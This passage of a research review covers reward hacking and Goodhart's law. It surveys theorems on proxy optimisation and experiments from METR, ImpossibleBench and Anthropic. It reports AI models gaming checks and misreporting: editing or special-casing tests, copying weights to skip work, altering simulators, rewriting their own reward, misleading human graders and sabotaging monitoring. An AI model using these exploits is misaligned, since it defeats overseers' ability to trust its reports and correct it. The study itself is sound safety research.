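If the true value of answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, raising its average by one point takes 0.5 nats. Gaining a point of average score by exploiting the error takes far more than that if the error has a light tail, but less if it has a heavy one. With a heavy tail, exploiting the largest errors takes the fewest nats. A model could gain 100 points of average score with about 0.003 nats by giving answers overrated by a million points one time in 10,000.

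The theorem makes this general. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with

E[U] > M and KL < ε

If V is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the divergence is that small. The score can therefore grow without limit while the true value ends up no better than at the start. The proof generalises the example above by giving the answers with scores above t a total probability of c/t and letting t grow. In the limit, the average score rises by at least c and the divergence shrinks to zero.

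Light-tailed, independent errors give the opposite result. If V and X are independent standard normals and the penalty is β times the divergence, the best policy has

E[V] = 1/β, E[U] = 2/β, KL = 1/β²

Halving the penalty doubles the true value, so loosening it always helps. Kwa and colleagues state that V grows without limit whenever the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper bound. Their printed proof is circular because it assumes the infinite limit it is meant to establish, but there is a direct argument. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the error factor cancels out of the average of V, so that average is the same as it would be with a perfect proxy.

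That argument depends entirely on independence, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A reward model's mistakes are usually related to the answer's quality. For example, confident nonsense can sound better than a careful reply. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. But a score of 10 almost never comes from an answer worth 10, because an ordinary answer with a large positive error is far more common. They give the limiting average of V as 0. It should be 1, because answers with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score than other ordinary answers do. Either way, the average stops growing however high the score goes.

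The main doubt about the heavy-tailed result is whether training would find the bad policies. The theorem proves only that they exist, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the score and the divergence. A model that gives a certain answer once in a billion attempts will rarely produce it during training, so training has little opportunity to reinforce it. They also sampled two open reward models and found them broadly consistent with light tails. Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but the capped reward can itself be a bad proxy. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

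If it did happen, an overseer might easily miss it. In the last row of the table, the divergence is almost zero, and an overseer who checked 100 random answers would miss every exploit about 90% of the time. Checking the highest-scoring answers would reveal the exploits at once.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is about capability itself. In its model, a designer fixes in advance a proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A very capable agent, which knows exactly how the world works, then chooses whatever policy maximises the expected proxy score.

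They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the whole world. The best expected value is V₀ under the first kind of ignorance and V̄ under the second, and they assume V̄ is much lower. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and call any value below it catastrophic.

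The theorem gives a minimum for how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward if the agent is to stay above that threshold. In a simplified case, every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and the minimum number of bits is

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. D is the KL divergence in bits between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄. The general theorem has the same form but replaces V̄ with a slightly larger number to allow for variation in the results.

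To see why the bound has this form, suppose the designer sorts all outcomes into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable, and doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy score in the achievable group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in every group. Each group requires D bits, and information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the requirements add up.

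The size of this bound depends on numbers nobody has measured. If one outcome in a million is safe, each is achievable with probability one in a billion, and the threshold is 0.5, the bound is about nine billion bits. That is roughly a gigabyte, a small dataset by current standards. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

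The weakest assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under it, learning that one power cut is bad gives no information about whether the next one is, but people and trained models routinely generalise from examples. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would still be huge, but they assume that either all the outcomes in a group are achievable or none are. If a group is as broad as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent can probably achieve some outcome in it, and the bound becomes small. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't establish that real proxies need an impossible amount of information.

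They also prove a result in favour of limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximises λ times the proxy score, minus the KL divergence from a harmless starting policy, so λ is the optimisation pressure. For any positive amount of information K, there is a proxy containing at most K bits and a pressure λ > 0 for which the expected true value exceeds V₀. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

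At very low pressure, the change in V is roughly λ times the covariance between proxy and true value over the starting policies, so any proxy that tends to favour the better policies helps at first. But the theorem only establishes that a good λ exists. A developer still has to find it, and the early improvement doesn't show at what λ the improvement will end.

Their example of a coding agent that manages a power grid shows what could happen past that point. The agent's reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Both measures look excellent until there is a catastrophic blackout.

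### When work gives way to manipulation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model of employees with several tasks. An AI agent divides a limited amount of effort, B, among N qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Each quality improves with effort, with diminishing returns. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what its designers really value, and a number between 0 and 1 gives the evaluation's share.

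They prove that the agent puts less effort into every unevaluated quality than the designers would want (or the same, if both would put in none), and that the overall result is worse than the best possible. Effort falls short because the unevaluated qualities have the lowest weight in the agent's behaviour relative to their true importance. If effort on them rose above the ideal level, effort on everything else would have to rise too, exceeding the budget.

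The loss may be small, though. Suppose two qualities are equally important, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one of them, at its correct weight. If the evaluation accounts for half of the agent's behaviour, effort splits 80–20 instead of 50–50, and the total value is only 5% below the best possible. If it accounts for 90%, the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23%. In both cases, a larger budget still improves both qualities, so in this part of the model a more capable agent always does more good, though not as much as it could.

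A second result concerns agents that use many tools. Every pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, there are 10 + 45 = 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless evaluation effort keeps up with this growth. They also claim that the distortion grows without limit, but that doesn't follow, because they never prove that lower coverage always means greater distortion. They say too that the agent over-invests in any quality whose weight in its behaviour exceeds its true weight. This is false as stated, because the agent may neglect that quality if another one is even more overweighted.

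The assumption that some qualities have no effect on the evaluation is also weaker than it looks. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers just one quality. But a single score can combine many qualities, and it would cause no distortion if it gave every quality its proper weight. Distortion depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much.

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given, which Wang and Huang call the *Goodhart regime*. In what they call the *Campbell regime*, the agent can also spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Their first conjecture is that the agent puts all its effort into work below a threshold of capability, B*, and puts some into manipulation above it.

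Diminishing returns make this plausible. In the square-root example, when the agent already spends e units on work, the return on one more unit is 1/(2√e), which falls from 0.5 at the first unit to 0.05 at the hundredth. If a unit of manipulation always returned 0.1, the agent would spend its first 25 units on work and everything beyond that on manipulation. Its goals wouldn't have changed, and its behaviour at a budget of 20 would have given no warning.

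The second conjecture is the **capability trap**. Up to B*, a more capable agent produces more true value, but for some range above it, a more capable agent may produce less. The first conjecture alone does not imply this decline. In the square-root example, work and true value would both level off once work reached 25 units. For true value to fall, manipulation must also do damage, for example by letting the agent neglect qualities that evaluators could once check.

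Wang and Huang say that neither conjecture is a theorem. They haven't proved in general that there is a single crossing point. Both conjectures also assume that evaluation becomes less effective, or at least no more effective, as agents become more capable, but evaluators with access to the same AI might keep up. The proved results concern neglect of what nobody measures, while the idea that extra capability could make things worse by corrupting the measurement is still a conjecture.

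### Remedies that come with proofs

The quantilizer has the simplest guarantee. Picking from the top fraction f can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/f, as the formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows. Expected harm can therefore grow by at most the same factor, which gives the bound of c/f, even if the proxy is badly wrong or its errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, an answer overrated by 1,000 points had a starting probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 could raise that to at most ten in a billion, whereas a KL penalty might let it reach one in a thousand.

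A quantilizer gives up performance in return. If true value is normally distributed and the proxy is perfect, picking at random from the top 10% of options gives an average of 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and picking from the top 1% gives 2.67. Picking the best of 1,000 options would give an average of 3.24. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, describes quantilizers as unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict everything the agent does and not only the dangerous parts.

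The designer also has to know how harmful the trusted distribution is and how much risk is acceptable. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate either. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also requires the designer to supply the threshold, and lists having the agent adjust it as an open problem. Long tasks make this harder. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of six steps with f = 0.1, the bound on harm grows tenfold at each step, or by a factor of a million in total. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but then the designer needs a trusted distribution of whole plans.

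Early stopping ends optimisation before the proxy and the true goal diverge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that provably avoids harm if the designer can supply an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and true reward functions. The argument is geometric and uses the same action counts as the hackability theorem. If the true reward is within 30° of the proxy, a change in behaviour 50° away from the proxy is at most 80° from the true reward, so it can't lower V. A change 70° away from the proxy could be 100° from the true reward and might lower V, so the method stops before making it.

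The guarantee holds only if the real angle is no larger than θ, the designer's bound. If the angle is larger, the result can be as bad in the worst case as with no stopping rule. If the bound is too cautious, training stops early and misses some of the possible improvement. The method also needs the action counts, which are hard to estimate in a large system. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers might estimate θ from the amount of training data and the way they learned the proxy. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation. But if the breaking point is unknowable, developers can't be sure that a particular limit falls short of it.

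The other remedy is to keep correcting the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in U is then a real gain in V, but someone has to make the robot preserve things that nobody has listed. They then let the person review the robot's work at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. Even these reviews guarantee nothing if the robot can waste resources, because it could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the person's best choice is to switch it off immediately.

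They prove that regular reviews can guarantee improvement if the robot is efficient, taking from omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy. At each review, the person puts into the proxy the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, when both are at 1. Once all four attributes reach 5, no pair is a better choice than any other, and optimisation should stop.

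The person must know which attributes currently matter most, and the robot must not interfere with the reviews. The robot must also act slowly enough. If it changes the world by at most ε per day and reviews are δ days apart, the proxy has to remain reliable for every state within a distance of εδ. A company with monthly reviews would have time to stop a recommendation system near the best point, where V is 20, if the system took a year to use up diversity and well-being. A system that took a week could lower V to 14.1 before the first review. If the system becomes twice as fast, people have to review it twice as often to keep the same guarantee.

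## Experiments that increase capability or optimisation pressure

The theorems describe when a proxy can fail, but not how often real training makes one fail. To find out, researchers have to make a system more capable, or make it optimise harder, and measure the proxy and the true goal separately each time. People mostly use proxies when they can't measure the true goal, so nearly every experiment uses a true goal that a computer can score.

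### A reward model in place of people

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* needed far more ratings than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model to supply them. This "gold" model has 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and comes from OpenAI's earlier work on RLHF. A language model wrote two answers to each request, and Gao and colleagues always labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

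The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is **overoptimisation**, which means pushing the proxy score past the point where the true goal stops improving. Two formulas fit the results. In both, R is the change in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

Best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

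The coefficient α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy model. In the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The following example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
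|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.0 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better for the user than picking the best of six. A developer who saw only the proxy score would still choose from 22,000, using thousands of times as much computing.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing the results of searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then did well at predicting the results of searches of up to 60,000.

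The true score declines more gently under reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, it peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and doesn't return to zero until d is 7.4. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence to produce the same improvement or the same damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of optimisation pressure within one method, but a poor way to compare methods.

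Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked higher and later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not improve the true score at any given divergence; it only made training settle earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

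Christiano worries that stronger systems exploit proxies more, so the size of the language model being optimised matters most for his scenario. The evidence here went against that worry. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, this evidence comes from only two sizes of model, both very weak by current standards.

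Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers paused at intervals to collect new ratings and train a new proxy. Dividing the same total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final true score by βd log k. In the second invented example, a single run to d = 7.4 ends with no gain, while four rounds covering the same distance gain about 5.1. This is a strong argument for repairing proxies regularly, but it is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first. For that to hold, raters would have to judge the later, stranger answers as well as they judged the early ones.

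### How much more feedback would help

Later work has repeated the design with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how the best achievable true score depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. They first proved a limit for a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement is at most roughly

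σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Whichever of the two resources runs out first sets the limit. With little data, more optimisation can't help, and with little optimisation, more data can't.

They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this function grows extremely slowly. If the curve continued, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The exact formula is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, and would lower that figure to 150 million.

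The formula also indicates how hard a developer can safely optimise. The best divergence grows roughly with the log of M, the amount of feedback, so 500 times as much feedback justifies only about 6 more nats. A company that optimises harder each year would need to multiply its feedback each year rather than add a fixed amount.

Larger reward models are not always safer, either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a common weakness in graders. The models ranked the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller models on most kinds of exploit. One model with 3 billion parameters ranked the good answer higher only 21% of the time when the bad answer had its hedges removed to sound more certain.

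This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Gao and colleagues compared models from one family trained on the same data, while these eight differ in many ways. But it means a developer can't judge how robust a reward model is from its size.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found cases in which overoptimisation did not follow a smooth curve, so developers who measured weak systems to forecast the behaviour of strong ones would have been wrong.

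The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxies for these simulations. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used the wrong measure for a concept, and some measured only part of the area that mattered. The largest networks were between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The researchers also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of the agents' information.

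Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, behaviour changed suddenly at some threshold of size.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the proxy is a high average speed. Small agents learn to merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Agents above a certain size stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. The cars on the motorway, which outnumber them, no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises even though the cars on the slip road never finish their journeys.

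Someone who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen sensible merging and no trend suggesting that a larger agent would park the car. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have revealed the problem either, since it was positive in most of the simulations where hacking occurred. During a slow takeoff, people would trust a new system largely because of years of experience with weaker ones, and that kind of experience would have misled them about four of these nine proxies.

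Some of the failures are open to dispute, though. The larger pandemic agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. It counts as a failure because the researchers' true reward also included the political damage from acting before the public could see a threat. The larger insulin agent reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. It fails only if the true goal is to save money. Many people would call either result an improvement. The three traffic proxies that failed are the clearest evidence. In *Riverraid*, larger agents mostly did better on both the proxy and the true goal.

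Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents without using the true reward, by measuring how differently they acted from a smaller, trusted agent. Different methods did well on different tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one task (guessing would score 50%).

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in language models. In its coding tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit the grader in 8% of cases, and models with 7 to 8 billion did so in 45% to 50%. The increase could still be gradual between those sizes.

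The same study asked models questions to test whether they had learned how the grader worked. Only models that had learned this visibly hacked it. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B showed the most knowledge of the grader but hacked less than other models with similar tuning, so an overseer who counted exploits would have underestimated what it could do.

### Frontier models that cheat on tests

By 2025, reward hacking was turning up in ordinary tests of the best models available, so researchers no longer had to build small agents with deliberately faulty rewards to see it.

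METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, saw reward hacking in a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. In one task, the model has to speed up a program that trains another model, and the program must still produce nearly the same weights. The scoring program measures the time and compares the weights, so the model can copy the finished weights and skip the training. METR reported hacking in almost every run of this task, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

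None of the instructions that METR tried came close to stopping reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI review (Rogero, 2026), gives the rates. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when the model was told not to cheat. It was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% with a plea that the results would help research on Alzheimer's disease.

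METR read the reasoning that models wrote before they answered and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the models knew users would not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. This bears on an old objection to Christiano's scenario, that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people mean. These models apparently did understand, at least in simple cases. Their training had rewarded high scores, and understanding what people intended didn't make them act on it.

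Another result in the same report is closer to the problem of goals that are hard to measure. METR gave an AI agent a small number of real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. This could happen without the agent cheating, because the tests left out much of what the reviewers cared about.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has cheated, because a clever shortcut may be legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by setting tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. It takes existing programming problems, each with a written description and a set of tests, and changes a test to contradict the description, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the correct answer is 2. Some versions include two tests that contradict each other. The instructions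 tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any test that is wrong. The model's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes, ideally zero.

On problems taken from large, real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote code that counted how often a test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created a piece of text that counted as equal to any other text, so two incompatible tests both passed.

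Small changes in the set-up made a large difference to how often models cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the large projects, however, using a strict prompt instead of a loose one reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting models give up and ask for human help worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly ended the cheating but also made models worse at solvable problems, because they could no longer learn from failed tests. More generally, the feedback that helps a model do a task also helps it learn how to satisfy the grader.

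Newer models continued to cheat in 2026. METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March (*Progress Report*, 2026). It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. On METR's hardest evaluation tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. However, METR knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These findings therefore resemble Part I of Christiano's essay much more than Part II.

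In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
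|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. This is Goodhart's law in its original sense, in which a statistic stops being informative to the people who rely on it. Here, that includes anyone who uses such estimates to judge how quickly AI is improving, and so how much time there is to fix problems.

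METR nevertheless took some comfort from the result. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had found and shared many incidents itself, which suggests that it would also have found something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but it means an overseer can't tell from a fall in detected cheating alone whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

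### Whether stronger models hack more

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero acknowledges this, even though MIRI, where Rogero works, is generally pessimistic about AI risk. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally do cheat more, but that newer Claude models cheat less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A report by the software company Cursor found the same overall trend, except in OpenAI's GPT models.

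*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite. It gives agents long programming projects with one set of tests they can see and another they can't, and measures how much worse they do on the hidden set. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, though it never disappeared. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that work with images as well as text, also found that larger models hacked less. Even in the best case, with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward, the hacking rate was still 11.9%.

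The studies disagree partly because they count different things. On *ImpossibleBench*, a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that refuses to cheat, so if two models try equally often, the more skilful one will have the higher cheating rate. *SpecBench* counts any code that works only for the visible tests, including honest but narrow solutions, which models that are better at programming write less often. Both trends could be correct, since stronger models may be less likely to overfit to the visible tests by accident but more likely to succeed when they cheat deliberately.

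Difficulty probably affects hacking as well. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models from different companies played text games in which a program could check for hacking, and most hacked more as the games got harder. Models whose memory lasted from one game to the next tended to keep hacking once they had started. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. But all their tasks were impossible, and a model has to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it.

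Harder tasks could reverse an apparent decline in hacking. Suppose, hypothetically, that every model hacks 2% of the tasks it can do and 50% of those it can't. Out of 100 tasks, a weaker model that can do 40 will hack about 31, and a stronger one that can do 80 will hack about 12. On a fixed set of tasks, hacking therefore seems to decline with capability. But people give stronger models harder work. If they raise the difficulty until the stronger model can do only 40 tasks in 100, it will also hack about 31, and its work will be harder to check.

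The kind of training may matter more than model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares models that share a base but differ in how much reinforcement learning they have had. Rogero reports that models with more of this training hacked more. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the effect of optimisation pressure more directly. They trained o3 to hold beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then put these in conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed.

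Hacking therefore won't necessarily disappear or increase as models improve. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, which suggests that developers can reduce the kinds of hacking they measure. It is less clear whether this also reduces the kinds they don't measure.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

A model that hacks its reward on one task may learn something general from it, which would be more serious than doing that task badly. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of cases, and after an artificial sequence of training. But neither retraining the models not to game tasks nor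 training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that came closer to ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack the tasks, as they expected. It also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero's summary, although none of this would have raised its score on the coding tasks.

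One explanation is that a model repeatedly rewarded for breaking rules learns that it is a rule-breaker, and may come to behave like one in general. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) suggests instead that the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and so as something to manipulate. Under the first explanation, a model might misbehave even when no one is grading it, whereas under the second it would misbehave mainly when there is a grader to fool.

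Anthropic first tried the usual fix, RLHF on ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations, so someone who judged it by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks. This is very close to what Wentworth predicted about training away the faults that raters see.

Preventing the hacks worked better, as did safety training on a wider variety of tasks. The most surprising of the more effective measures was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it is now following instructions, and the other misbehaviour largely fails to develop. Developers can also see the flaws in their rewards.

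Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works and that it has gaps. Dubiński and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that common remedies for this kind of spread can leave misbehaviour that returns only in particular contexts. Inoculation also doesn't fix the proxy. It usefully limits the harm that a bad reward does to the rest of a model's behaviour, but users still don't get the work they asked for.

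### A true goal that someone can measure

Each of these experiments needs a way to tell when the proxy has failed. Gao and colleagues use the gold model, Pan and colleagues use a second formula in the simulator, *ImpossibleBench* uses a contradiction that its designers inserted, and *SpecBench* uses a hidden set of tests. Nobody in Christiano's scenario has such a check. The experiments therefore give good evidence that proxies and goals diverge under optimisation pressure, but very little about whether people would notice if the proxy were their only evidence.

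The gold model also leaves out the first of the two gaps in RLHF, between what people want and what they choose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. They mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. In their set-up, such a trick would count as success if the gold model scored it highly. Performance on the true goal might therefore peak earlier than the gold score does, by an amount the experiment can't estimate.

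Other features of the experiments' designs could exaggerate the problem. Most hold the proxy fixed, whereas companies revise theirs. In *ImpossibleBench*, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can't pass honestly, and few users give a model tests like that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concludes that models clearly can behave in these ways, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would under naturalistic conditions. METR's evaluations reduce that uncertainty for programming, since nobody designed those tasks to invite cheating, but their figures cover only the cheating that METR detected.

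Researchers study coding, games and simulated traffic because they can check the results, and this choice of tasks creates a bias that larger experiments won't remove. Developers can check the results of these tasks too. A company that finds its model failing hidden tests can add those tests to its training and write new ones. Nobody could write such tests for legal strategy, policy advice or alignment research. METR's small comparison of automated tests with human review is the closest to that kind of work, and it depended on reviewers who could recognise good code.

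## Experiments on whether human and automated graders notice

In the experiments with gold models and contradictory tests, researchers could detect automatically when the proxy had failed. To test whether people can detect such failures, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know but can hide from the graders.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model reads a long passage, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the second, another model of the same size writes a program, and an average of 34 hidden tests determine whether it works.

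The graders were 35 experienced readers, hired through a freelancing site, and 10 students who knew the programming language well. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and no grader knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

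The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest hidden tests. This imitated the graders, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

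| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more accurate, but graders approved of them more. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward model, graders did worse than a coin toss.

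Between 71% and 90% of graders made more mistakes after training, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible graders can't explain this. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the errors that graders usually look for first. In one example, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test its graders wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The original model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed the first test a grader tried. This is close to Wentworth's expectation that RLHF would remove only the faults raters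 notice.

The time limit makes the reading result less alarming than it looks. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. Graders had about three minutes, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. Wen and colleagues didn't test how graders with more time or skill would do, but they note that companies often use ratings from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each. Giving more time to the people who supply the training ratings may not be enough to solve the problem, since the first reward model was based on judgements from people who had no time limit.

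The programming reward was also very narrow, and a developer could easily add more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The reward therefore caused the problem, and better grading would have reduced it.

### How people rate agreeable advice

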